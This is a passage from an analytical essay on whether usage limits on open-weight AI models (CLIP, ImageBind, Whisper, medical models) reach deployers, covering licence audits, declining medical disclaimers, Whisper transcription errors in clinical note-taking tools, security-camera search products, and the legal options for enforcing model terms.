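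The objection doesn't invalidate the audits, however. Jewitt and colleagues point out that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even when its own code has a different licence. ScanCode can find several licences in one repository, so an application that included the model's terms should have counted as keeping them, provided that ScanCode recognised the text. The 0.4% therefore suggests that very few developers include a copy of the terms, though it can't show how many were obliged to.

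Estimating the rate of breaches would require a random sample of repositories. For each one, somebody would have to check whether it contains the weights, whether it includes the model's terms, and what the model's licence requires in that situation. They would also have to check what the application does, since a free hobby project may comply with a non-commercial licence.

Until somebody does this, the audits are better evidence that information about restrictions gets lost than that anyone broke the law. In roughly a third of the links, a person who checked only the application's licence would have missed a restriction on the model. *Don't Trust the Label* gives the example of ai-gradio, an application with no declared licence that uses a model called SOLAR. SOLAR's licence forbids commercial use, but a company that adopted ai-gradio would not learn this from the application's licensing.

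### Even a copyright notice gets lost

The February 2026 audit *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* gives some reason to doubt that developers drop restrictive terms because they want to escape them. It covers models with the MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences, which require very little of anyone who redistributes the work, mainly including the licence text and copyright notice.

Most model makers don't supply both the full licence text and a copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, 95.8% lacked the full text, and only 132 had both. Large organisations did no better. Seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face had both.

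Jewitt and colleagues then took the models that had both and checked whether applications kept the copyright notice. They found it in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. Their method required an exact match apart from punctuation and capital letters, so they would have missed a reworded notice. Applications that download the model when they run may also not need to include one. Even so, nearly all developers left the notice out, although they gain nothing by doing so. This looks more like inattention than evasion, and a model maker who expects a research-only statement to be passed on more often than a copyright notice is probably too hopeful.

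### Derivatives keep the label but shorten the card

The objection about separate code is much weaker for derivatives, because a fine-tuned or compressed model contains the original model in altered form. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of parent models and their derivatives in 320,065 cases and found that the label changed in 15% of them. This is a far better record than that of the applications, although permissive licences are so common on Hugging Face that keeping the parent's label is often no burden.

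Licence changes from parent model to derivative mostly run in one direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fits these changes, and 84% of the changes follow it. Most of the licences near the start are restrictive, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and permissive and copyleft licences are more common towards the end. Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, yet when a derivative's licence label differs from Gemma's, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. These relabelled derivatives are stronger evidence of a breach than a permissive label on an application, though some uploaders may have included the agreement and picked the wrong label.

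Cards change more than licences do, and they get much shorter. About 30% of derivatives have cards with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and Laufer and colleagues suspect that the text comes from fine-tuning software. They measured length and wording, so they can't say how many derivatives lost an intended-use statement. A short card might link to the parent's, and a long one might never have had a limit. But software that fills in cards from a template will include a limit only if somebody has programmed it to. Its developers could make it copy the parent's out-of-scope section by default, which would probably preserve more limits than asking thousands of uploaders to do it.

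### How much of this concerns images and text

The main results of these audits cover language, image, speech and other models together, so none of the percentages above is specific to multimodal models.

*Don't Trust the Label* reports more specific figures for two datasets. Wukong100m is a large set of images with Chinese captions, and its licence forbids commercial use and derivatives, but none of its 89 downstream models keeps the restriction. ImageNet-1K, which has no declared licence, was used to train 243 of the models, 208 of which have a definite licence label. Both figures are about the step from data to model, where the law is less settled because courts haven't agreed on whether a model has to follow the licence of its training data.

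The audits also can't detect whether CLIP's limits were passed on, because OpenAI put them on the model card and not in the licence. Copies and applications could omit all of them without causing a licence conflict.

### Warnings in answers about medical images

People who use an assistant built on one of these models are unlikely to look for the model card, so the only warning they see may be a disclaimer in the answer. The model generates this disclaimer itself rather than copying it from the card, but it is the last chance to tell a patient that the answer doesn't come from a doctor.

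Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often commercial models gave such disclaimers. They submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays, 500 photographs of skin conditions and 500 written medical questions to every model, three times each. The questions about images were ones a patient might ask, such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

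For images, the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% among models released in 2023 to 1.05% among those released in 2025. For text questions, it fell from 26.3% for 2022 releases to 0.97% for 2025 releases, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the models were tested between February and April 2025, so the results compare older and newer models over the same period.

The 1.05% doesn't fit the rest of the results. Two of the four 2025 models that handled images, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never gave a disclaimer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one only for 3.1% of the skin images. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A plain average of the four models is about 10%, half the 2023 rate. That is a much smaller fall than 1.05% would be, and the average hides a large difference between companies.

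Sharma and colleagues also found that models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers. This may only be because newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers. Models gave disclaimers more often for serious images. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added one for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of those in the most suspicious category.

The low rates depend on a strict definition. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and found that 97% of 908 answers to patients' text questions recommended a medical professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues'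 test, but 89% of its answers in the later study told the patient to see a doctor, sometimes urgently. The questions also differed, since Reis and colleagues chose patients with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom a referral is the obvious advice.

The advice to "see a doctor about this" isn't the same as a limit on the model, though it may well be more useful to a patient. A patient can follow the advice and still believe that the model read the X-ray correctly.

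Answers about images seem to carry fewer warnings even under a looser definition. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten assistants on back pain in November 2025 and counted phrases such as "please consult a professional doctor" as disclaimers. They found a disclaimer in 207 of 250 answers to text questions (82.8%) but in only 14 of 50 answers about cases with scans (28%). The 50 answers cover just five cases, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. In three of the five, they had the assistants write a radiology report, and an assistant may reasonably treat that as a request from a professional. The gap could be smaller for ordinary patients, but warnings were rarer where they were more needed, because the assistants were much less reliable on the scans than on the text.

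These studies are about general commercial assistants, most of which their makers have since replaced, not research prototypes. Sharma et al. and Reis et al. sent their questions to the models through a programming interface, so they wouldn't have seen a notice that a company displays on its own website. A fixed notice of that kind is more dependable for a developer who wants a limit to reach patients, because it appears whether or not the model generates a warning. It also works for an encoder, which outputs only a score.

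## Checking whether deployers keep within the limit

A developer can read and understand a model's limits and still use it for an excluded purpose. Outsiders can check whether this has happened using four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Download or run counts | Somebody, or some software, fetched or ran the model | Who did it, and what for |
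| A product whose maker names the model | A company has put that model into a product | How well the product works |
| Measured performance in the product | How often the product fails under the test conditions | Whether the failures hurt anyone |
| Documented harm | An error reached a real person | Which model made the error, unless somebody names it |

The last two kinds count against a particular model only if someone can show that the product contains it. A hospital might find errors in a quarter of its automated notes without knowing which model generated the notes.

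The evidence a checker needs depends partly on how the limit is worded. OpenAI excludes every deployed use of CLIP, so one deployed product that contains CLIP is enough to show that someone has gone outside the limit, though probably not that they broke a contract. Google allows developers to use MedGemma after validating or adapting it, so a checker would also have to find out whether the developer had done so.

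### Download and run counts

In August 2026, Hugging Face listed 6.4 million downloads for one version of OpenAI's CLIP, but this count is very weak evidence of deployed use. A software company could automatically test its code 1,000 times a day and download a fresh copy of CLIP each time, adding 30,000 downloads a month without a single user. The count can also be far too low. A camera company could download CLIP once and install it on 10,000 cameras, adding only one download to the total.

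Some of the downloads probably come from people generating images. The original code for the image generator Stable Diffusion downloads this version of CLIP and uses its text encoder to turn the user's prompt into embeddings. A company that sells such a generator as a service has deployed part of CLIP, and OpenAI's exclusion covers that deployment. But OpenAI's main reason for the exclusion doesn't fit this use well, because an image generator doesn't choose from a list of categories.

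Replicate's page for its hosted copy of ImageBind has a note limiting the model to research and experimentation, and lists 9.5 million runs. A run is slightly better evidence of use than a download, because the model has at least processed something. But if each run handles one picture, a single customer, such as a university using the model for research, could account for all the runs by processing 9.5 million photographs.

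Replicate's hosting of ImageBind may be better evidence of whether deployers keep within the limit than the model's run count there. Replicate charges for running models, and ImageBind's licence rules out commercial use. Replicate could argue that it sells computing time and that the research limit applies to its customers instead.

### Security cameras that search with CLIP

Several video-security companies advertise searches and alarms that use CLIP or a similar model. The clearest example is *Reconfigurable, Prompt-Based Video Detection at the Edge with OpenAI's CLIP and Nx*, a May 2025 post by Network Optix, which makes software for managing security cameras. Customers would describe in plain language what each camera should look for, such as a crash, an open flame or a person lying down. When CLIP finds a match, the software can sound an alarm or send an email.

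Network Optix also suggests searching months of stored footage for a lost item, such as a passport in an airport. This is almost exactly the station guard's search, which OpenAI's wording excludes.

At the time, Network Optix said only that developers could test the CLIP integration "later this year", so the post alone is evidence of a plan. Intel's *Rockets to Retail* is stronger evidence because it states in the present tense that Network Optix platforms integrate OpenAI's CLIP. It also describes city traffic engineers and university campuses using the platform to search for or set alerts for traffic crashes and people fighting. It isn't clear that those customers' searches run on CLIP. But watching a campus for fights is surveillance in the ordinary sense, and a company is offering CLIP for that kind of work.

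One of Network Optix's examples also shows why OpenAI wanted testing. The company explains CLIP by imagining it with two options, "car crash" and "empty highway". A busy road with no crash fits neither, so the list has the same fault as the one without a "child" category in OpenAI's experiment. Adding "normal traffic" would probably help, but someone has to think of it and then test the new list.

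Even a rare error adds up on a camera that runs continuously. Software that checks one frame a second checks 86,400 a day. If one frame in 10,000 produced a false match, there would be about nine false matches a day on one camera and about 2,600 on a site with 300 cameras. Many would come from neighbouring frames, so there would be fewer separate alarms. Network Optix gives no error rate for any prompt, so a buyer can't do this calculation with real figures.

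It is often harder to tell which model a company uses. The chip maker Hailo demonstrates searching recorded footage with CLIP and suggests queries such as "person with red backpack near entrance". *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search*, by the camera company Verkada, describes cropping out each person or vehicle that its cameras detect and turning the crops into embeddings with a version of a CLIP model. But "CLIP" can also mean one of LAION's models, some of whose cards lack OpenAI's exclusions. A checker therefore has to know exactly which weights a company uses before looking up the limit.

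In an April 2026 white paper, Axis, another camera company, describes the model behind its search as a pre-trained open-source foundation model that Axis optimised for surveillance. That description is too vague to identify the right model card. As safeguards of its own, Axis restricts offensive words in searches and logs every search, which could help an employer catch a guard who was using the tool to follow someone.

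Companies that name the model they use are the easiest to check and therefore to criticise. If critics criticise only those companies, others will learn to write "a foundation model" instead of naming the model.

### Whisper in the consulting room

The best-documented case of a company going against a model maker's advice involves sound rather than images. OpenAI's Whisper is an open-weight model that turns recorded speech into text. In its model card, OpenAI lists AI researchers as the main intended users but adds that developers may find the model useful too, which is a much milder limit than CLIP's. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends testing it in the particular setting before deployment. It also warns that Whisper may write down words that nobody spoke, an error called hallucination.

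OpenAI concedes on the same card that, after release, it is "impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses".

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that hospitals were using Whisper anyway (*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*). They found that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a note-taking tool from the company Nabla. The tool records a patient's visit, transcribes it with a model derived from Whisper and drafts a summary for the medical record. Nabla estimated that it had covered 7 million visits.

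Whether this goes against OpenAI's advice depends on what "decision-making contexts" means. The advice seems to apply, at least in spirit, because the next doctor will read the tool's notes and prescribe based on them. Nabla could argue, though, that the doctor makes the decisions and the tool only takes notes. The same question came up with the radiologist's draft report.

Hint Health is another such company besides Nabla. It added Whisper to its app through OpenAI's paid service, Fox reports in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. OpenAI told Fox that its policies for that service prohibit certain high-stakes uses, whereas it only recommends against them for the downloadable model.

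### How often Whisper invents text

The main measurement comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 13,140 clips, each about ten seconds long, from recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran every clip through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023, then checked by hand the clips where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said.

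In one clip, somebody says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this fairly well and then added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. On a second run, it added a different recipe.

The researchers found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total, in at least one of the two runs. Counting each run separately, 312 of about 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text. The true rate may have been higher, because the method would miss an invention that was identical in both runs. Clips from speakers with aphasia produced invented text more often than the others (1.7% against 1.2%), probably because those speakers pause more and Whisper tends to fill silence with text.

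Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the bad transcripts as harmful. That figure includes phrases like "Thank you for watching", which a doctor would probably delete. The 13% with made-up names, relationships or health conditions would be more worrying in a medical record, because a reader could mistake them for something the patient said.

The 1.2% rate applies to ten-second clips, and medical visits last much longer. Visits averaged 7.6 minutes for one group of emergency doctors in Canada, which is about 46 clips. If each clip had an independent 1.2% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention in a visit of that length would be 1 − 0.988⁴⁶, or about 43%. For an hour-long recording, it would be about 99%.

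This calculation helps explain the much higher figures in Burke and Schellmann's article. One researcher told them he had found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer had found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Both counted whole transcripts, while Koenecke and colleagues counted clips. The calculation is only a rough guide, because inventions probably cluster around pauses and Whisper may behave differently on a continuous recording.

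Whisper also improved. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips that had produced invented text, only 12 still did so in December 2023. The same clips had failed in 312 of 374 attempts that spring, so the drop wasn't just luck. In a random sample of 250 clips from the full set, one produced invented text that hadn't appeared before. That sample is too small to give a reliable new rate, but the 1.4% figure is out of date as a measure of Whisper's current error rate.

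Schellmann co-wrote both the article and the study, so they aren't fully independent. The study tested Whisper itself on interviews and retold fairy tales, and didn't test Nabla's product or include any medical visits.

### Nabla's defence

Nabla relied heavily on that last point. In a reply two days after the article, Nabla (2024) said it had used Whisper as a starting point and trained its own model on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical conversations. Another system splits each draft note into separate facts and keeps only those it can confirm from the transcript and the patient's background information. The doctor then reviews the note.

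The fact check can miss transcription errors because it compares the note with the transcript, not the recording. If the speech model puts an imaginary drug in the transcript, the fact checker will find the drug there and may well approve it. After that, only the doctor's memory or the original audio can reveal the mistake.

Nabla doesn't keep the audio by default. Clinicians can store the recording of a particular visit if their employer's policy allows it and the patient consents. Nabla's reason is privacy, which is fair, since a permanent archive of medical conversations would itself be a risk. But without recordings, nobody can count the errors later.

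Nabla also wrote that it had processed 9 million visits and had never received reports of hallucination as a significant issue. Those reports can only come from clinicians who notice something wrong, so a busy doctor who skims a plausible note won't report any errors in it.

In a second post on 30 October, Nabla (2024) reported running its own model on the 187 clips that Koenecke and colleagues had selected because Whisper failed on them. Nabla's reviewers checked the results three times and found no invented text. This is decent evidence that the extra training changed the model, but it isn't a fair estimate of how often the model invents text, because a model with different weaknesses could get all 187 clips right and still fail on others.

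Speech systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies also invented nothing comparable on the 187 clips, but the same objection applies to them. Running Nabla's model on all 13,140 clips would have been a better test. Nabla promised to publish its code for the experiment, but the post still says the company is working on it.

### Did Nabla's testing meet OpenAI's condition?

On Whisper's model card, OpenAI advises testing the model in its setting and, separately, avoiding high-risk domains. A company in Nabla's position can argue that it did the testing, but that only justifies use in a high-risk domain if the limit makes an exception for well-tested models, and OpenAI doesn't say that it does.

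Most patients would care less about this than about whether the tests were any good. To be convincing, Nabla would have to compare its notes with recordings of real visits before release and publish the error rate. The study wouldn't have to be enormous. If Nabla checked 3,000 visits and found no invented text, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one visit in 1,000 has any. At the Canadian average of 7.6 minutes per visit, that is 380 hours of audio, and Nabla had already annotated 7,000 hours for training. Nabla says that professional medical scribes evaluate each new version, so it may have figures like this, but neither post includes them.

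The finished product has been tested independently. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Nabla, to use Microsoft's rival product DAX, or to write notes as usual. The trial began on 4 November 2024, a week after Nabla's first reply, and lasted two months. Doctors in the Nabla group used it in about 7,000 visits.

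On a five-point scale of how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, the doctors gave Nabla an average of 2.8 and DAX 2.7, which the researchers summarise as "occasionally". One mild adverse event was also recorded. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common errors were missing information and wrong pronouns. Invented text therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem, which fits Nabla's account.

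But this survey records what doctors noticed rather than counting errors, and doctors can easily miss an invented detail that reads naturally. The trial also came after tens of thousands of clinicians had started using the product, so it isn't evidence that anyone did this kind of testing before deployment, as OpenAI recommended.

Doctors using Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group. A hospital manager can measure that saving every week, so it unsurprisingly matters more to them than a paragraph on a model card.

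### What has happened since

The publicity doesn't appear to have slowed Nabla's growth. In October 2024 the company claimed more than 45,000 clinicians, well above the Associated Press figure. By August 2026 it claimed more than 85,000 clinicians and 20 million visits a year.

Outsiders can't tell whether Nabla still uses anything derived from Whisper. In July 2026 Nabla (2026) announced a dictation app for Apple computers and said that it had rebuilt its speech software to run on them, but it didn't mention Whisper. If the company has moved to a different model, OpenAI's advice no longer applies to it.

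Other clinical users of Whisper are easier to identify. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes a note-taking tool for emergency doctors at Alberta Health Services, a Canadian province's public health system. The tool transcribed speech with WhisperX, an extension of Whisper, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the notes. Between November 2024 and July 2025, 198 doctors used it in 22,148 sessions. Alberta has since approved an expansion to 850 doctors.

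Vaid and colleagues report how much the doctors used the tool and what it cost (less than $30 per doctor per month), but not how accurate it was. Doctors on the development team gave weekly feedback, which is a kind of testing, but the formal evaluation of note quality was to come with the expansion. In its card, OpenAI recommends robust evaluation before deployment. Alberta is better placed than Nabla to evaluate accuracy after deployment, because it has more than 2,800 hours of audio, which Vaid and colleagues suggest using to check the transcripts.

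There is also growing evidence of errors in products whose underlying model nobody has named:

- *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three AI note-taking products wrote from 142 consultations. A panel confirmed 618 of 5,898 suspected errors. Many were repeats, and the number of distinct errors was somewhere between about 265 and 529, depending on what counts as a repeat. The products are anonymous, and none of them gave the researchers a version number.
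- Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports on findings from Healthwatch England, which represents patients. Twenty-seven such products were in use.
- Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, tells the story of a patient who agreed to an AI transcription and later found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter.

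The patient's case is the kind of harm one would expect from OpenAI's warning, but it should not be counted as a Whisper failure, because the error could have come from another speech model or from the language model that wrote the letter. If deployers named the model in each product, researchers could connect such errors to a model card.

### What carries over to images

Whisper's error rate can't be used to estimate CLIP's, because CLIP outputs scores and can't generate a made-up sentence. An assistant such as LLaVA-Med can describe a finding that isn't on the X-ray, but someone would have to measure how often it does.

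A low error rate per clip became a high rate per visit, and a low error rate per image can likewise become a high rate per scan when each scan has hundreds of slices. A maker who reports an error rate should therefore give it for the unit that matters to the user, such as the patient or the day of footage.

Images make checking easier in one way. Hospitals normally keep scans and security companies often keep footage for months, so a tester can compare the output with the original long afterwards. Missed results are harder to catch. If a search of the footage fails to find a passport, the guard will probably conclude that the cameras didn't capture it, and nobody will record an error.

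Companies that adapt image models will also argue, as Nabla did about Whisper, that their version is no longer the original model. Camera companies adapt models too, as Axis did. Extra training can fix a weakness or add a new one, so neither the original maker's test results nor the developer's assurance establishes how good the adapted model is. It is sensible to assume that the original limit still applies until the developer publishes a test of the adapted model.

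Free-text search makes the testing defence especially hard to make. Nabla's product does one job, so a large enough sample of visits could test it properly. Network Optix sells search for anything a customer can describe, which no company can fully test in advance. Like the hospital with its search tool, it could offer a menu of tested searches and label everything else as untested. Otherwise each customer has to do the testing, and a hotel looking for lost bags is unlikely to know how.

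### Looking for clinical use of medical image models

For the medical models, a checker should first separate clinical use from research. A paper that tests LLaVA-Med on stored scans describes the kind of use Microsoft intended, even if the researchers work in a hospital. The paper is evidence of clinical use only if the model's answers reached someone who was treating the patient.

A hospital product that names LLaVA-Med would be enough to show a conflict with Microsoft's exclusion. If the product named MedGemma instead, a reviewer would still have to check whether the developer had met Google's conditions.

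Hospitals that buy these products can find out more than outsiders can. Before signing a contract, they can ask which model and version the product contains and how often it was wrong on patients like theirs. They can also ask the vendor to tell them when the model changes, which would have prevented the current uncertainty about Nabla and Whisper.

### Where limits seem to have held

Vaid and colleagues list the licences of the models and software in Berta and state that the project complies with the acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama 3, but they don't discuss OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in high-risk domains. They may have addressed only the terms that bound them, since Meta's policy is part of its licence and OpenAI's advice is only on a model card. This is just one example of developers paying attention to a limit, and complying with Meta's policy probably took little effort.

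Licences also seem to have influenced a few other developers, including Chern and colleagues, who kept Meta's research-only terms for their version of Chameleon, and the project that ran the Kurdish speech models unmodified. Superlinked's comparison of CLIP versions was flawed, but it was an attempt to steer companies away from a restricted model.

Compliance is much harder to see than a breach. A company that reads CLIP's model card and then trains its own model or pays for a commercial alternative has nothing to announce. Network Optix, by contrast, has good reason to advertise. A comparison based on public web pages will therefore overstate the share of companies in breach. A fairer study would start with companies that had considered a restricted model and ask each of them what it chose and why.

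## Acting on a breach: detection, takedown and the courts

A maker who suspects that a company is putting a research prototype to a forbidden use can confirm that the model is in the company's product, write to the company, end its licence, ask hosting sites to remove copies and, finally, sue. Each step gets harder once strangers have copies of the weights. By early 2025, apparently no maker had sued over such a use.

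### Confirming which model is in the product

The best evidence that a product uses a model is a statement by the product's company, such as Network Optix's post about CLIP. Without one, the model's maker has to compare the product's output with the model's.

This is easy if the product returns embeddings, because an exact copy of the model turns the same picture into the same numbers, apart from rounding. If the product returns only ranked search results, as many do, the maker can upload pairs of pictures and record which one ranks higher for a given caption. Suppose an unrelated model would agree with CLIP on 80% of such pairs. It would agree on 20 pairs in a row about 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰), and on 40 in a row about 0.01% of the time. LAION's models probably agree with OpenAI's more often than that, so the maker should pick pairs on which the two disagree. If the company has trained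 its copy of CLIP further, that copy will also disagree with the original on some pairs.

Before release, a maker can also fingerprint an assistant by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a product gives that answer years later, it probably contains the model. Another option is a watermark, a hidden pattern in generated text or pictures. An encoder generates neither, so watermarks don't suit it, but a maker could fingerprint it by training it to give a secret picture an implausibly high match with an unrelated caption.

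Identifying the model behind a product doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have permission to use it. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2. A developer then found evidence that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) describes the questions about licensing and attribution that followed. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's reply, which congratulated Cursor and explained that it was using the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, in "an authorized commercial partnership".

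The developer had the right model, but it would have been wrong to call the use a breach. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that hosting companies like this one preserve licence obligations in theory but make them invisible in practice. A maker who sees an unexplained use should therefore first check whether the user is a customer of one of its partners.

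### What the tracking tools can do

In their 2025 paper on behavioural-use licences, McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether users obey the terms as "severely lacking" and call for better ones. They collected licence data for 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had a licence, and analysed the licences that people made with the team's own licence generator. These data measure how many makers adopt the licences but don't include a count of breaches.

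Existing software can scan code to detect that a project loads a certain model, but it is much worse at identifying the project's purpose. The same few lines of code could sort a radiologist's teaching slides or decide whose scan a doctor reads first. The licence generator gives each licence a unique identifier and a QR code that let readers check the original wording, but these don't help when a deployer has dropped the licence.

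McDuff and colleagues suggest a public place to report violations, modelled on a question-and-answer site for open-source software, along with better fingerprints and watermarks. They also expect that some developers who lack such tools will weaken their models on forbidden subjects before release.

Public reporting seems the most promising way to detect breaches of limits on purpose, because a hospital employee can see what a tool is used for, which a code scan can't show. But the people most affected often can't report a breach because they don't know a model is involved. Small laboratories would probably gain most from a public reporting service, since McDuff and colleagues point out that these laboratories may struggle to find out how others use their models.

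### Writing to the deployer

The maker should then send a letter naming the exact model and version, describing the evidence, quoting the limit on use, and explaining what would settle the matter, such as a published test, a notice to customers or the model's removal.

The maker also has to be honest about whether the limit is a licence term or advice. OpenAI couldn't accuse Network Optix of breaking CLIP's MIT licence by selling searches that run on the model, because that licence permits commercial use. OpenAI could point to the model card and ask for error rates, but Network Optix would be free to ignore the request.

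Letters demanding compliance may work even when the terms would be hard to enforce in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) are mostly sceptical of these terms, but they accept that a company may obey them to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They also cite research in which people felt they should keep to a contract that no court would enforce. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Some disputes therefore probably end without a public record.

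A letter objecting to a breach works only if the recipient has something to lose, so it is unlikely to worry an anonymous uploader or a company in a country where the maker would never sue.

### Ending the licence and removing copies

Ending a licence works well when the maker runs the model, because closing the user's account also ends their access to it. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its service to build an imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips that could talk to voters. Henderson and Lemley report that OpenAI cited its usage policies.

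Once a user has downloaded the weights, ending the licence changes only the user's legal position. Meta's Chameleon licence requires users to delete the model after termination, but Meta can't check whether they do.

Asking a hosting site to remove a copy at least makes the model harder to find. The best-documented attempt involved the first version of LLaMA, a text model that Meta released in early 2023 only to approved researchers. After copies of the weights spread online, Meta sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), including one to GitHub in March 2023. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as more copies appeared and some recipients contested the requests.

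A DMCA request is quick because the site usually removes the material before any dispute is settled. But the maker has to claim copyright, and it is doubtful that copyright covers model weights. If the uploader formally objects, the site will normally restore the material unless the maker goes to court within about two weeks. An uploader can therefore easily contest a request, and the maker then has to decide whether to risk a lawsuit that tests the copyright claim.

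A site can also remove a model for breaking the site's own rules. This avoids the copyright problem, because the uploader accepted those rules when opening an account. Chae and colleagues propose that sites remove, delist or restrict models that people have repeatedly misused. This policy would be sensible for models that are mainly useful for harm, but it fits a research prototype less well. Thousands of researchers use the original CLIP page, as do the camera companies, and removing it would cut off all of them.

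Removing every copy of CLIP from Hugging Face wouldn't stop the product from working either, because Cubert's customers run the model offline from a saved file.

### Whether a maker could win in court

Henderson and Lemley's argument concerns American law and has five parts:

1. A maker can enforce a limit on use through copyright or through contract.
2. Copyright works only if the maker owns a copyright in what the user copied, and model weights probably don't have one.
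3. A contract binds only someone who agreed to it.
4. Even where there is an agreement, federal copyright law may override it.
5. Most limits on open-weight models will therefore be hard to enforce.

If a company uses ordinary software outside the terms of its licence, the owner can often sue for copyright infringement. A federal appeals court upheld open-source conditions on this basis in 2008. But copyright may not protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, because American law requires a human author. The Copyright Office looks for a person who had "creative control" and "actually formed" the work. Engineers choose a model's data and training method, but an automated process sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley add that weights are functional, like a procedure, and copyright doesn't cover procedures.

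Compiled software also looks like a mass of meaningless numbers, yet courts protect it. Henderson and Lemley answer this objection by arguing that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. The distinction is fairly convincing, but no court has settled the question.

A maker could instead claim copyright in the training data, but most makers collected it automatically from websites and don't own it. Arguing that the weights contain the data would also help the artists and writers who are suing AI companies. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but users can often replace that code, as people do when they run CLIP through the Sentence Transformers library.

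This is a particular problem for ImageBind because its licence, like other Creative Commons licences, puts no conditions on uses that would be lawful without permission. If the weights have no copyright, a company may not need Meta's permission, and the ban on commercial use would then not apply.

A contract requires agreement, but not copyright. Under one federal appeals court's approach, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, courts enforce online terms that a user must click to accept and generally don't enforce terms that are merely posted on a site. A notice beside a sign-in button saying that continuing means acceptance falls in between. Meta's form for Chameleon is a click-to-accept agreement, while a model card on GitHub is much closer to terms merely posted on a site.

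A contract also doesn't follow the weights to the next person. The table applies this to the usual ways of getting a model.

| How the deployer got the model | Did it agree to the maker's terms? | The maker's most practical option |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked to accept them before downloading | Yes | A letter, then a claim for breach of contract |
| Downloaded from an open page with a link to the card | Probably not | A letter that relies on the reasons for the limit |
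| Downloaded a stranger's copy | No, unless the copy had its own acceptance form | A request to the site that hosts the copy |
| Pays a hosting company to run it | Usually only to the host's terms | A request to the hosting company |

Congress decided what copyright covers, and under a doctrine called federal preemption, some courts won't let a company use a contract to gain the same control over material that copyright leaves free. But in 1996 a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, even though copyright didn't protect the facts in it. That ruling is encouraging for makers of research-only models, because their licences have a very similar term.

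Other courts are less willing. In 2022 another federal appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode the contract. A maker's chances may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses have a better chance in court than bans on competing with the maker, because protecting privacy or safety is different from controlling copies. A clause against tracking people might survive for that reason. But they doubt that every such ban is desirable, and call blanket bans on medical diagnosis "arguably socially harmful".

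**Remedies.** The maker would also have to prove a loss. A laboratory that gives its model away loses no sales when a camera company uses it, so a court might award very little money. A court order to stop the use would help more, but it would bind only the company in that case.

Other laws don't fill the gap. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the main American anti-hacking law doesn't cover the misuse of lawfully obtained files. Trade-secret law is also a poor fit, because weights are no longer secret once their maker publishes them.

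Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may be enforceable, especially against a user who agreed to them directly. A maker would have its strongest case against a company that clicked to accept a research-only licence and then sold the model in a product, and its weakest against one that took ImageBind from a re-upload and never saw the card. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and European law, but contract rules differ from country to country.

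### The court record

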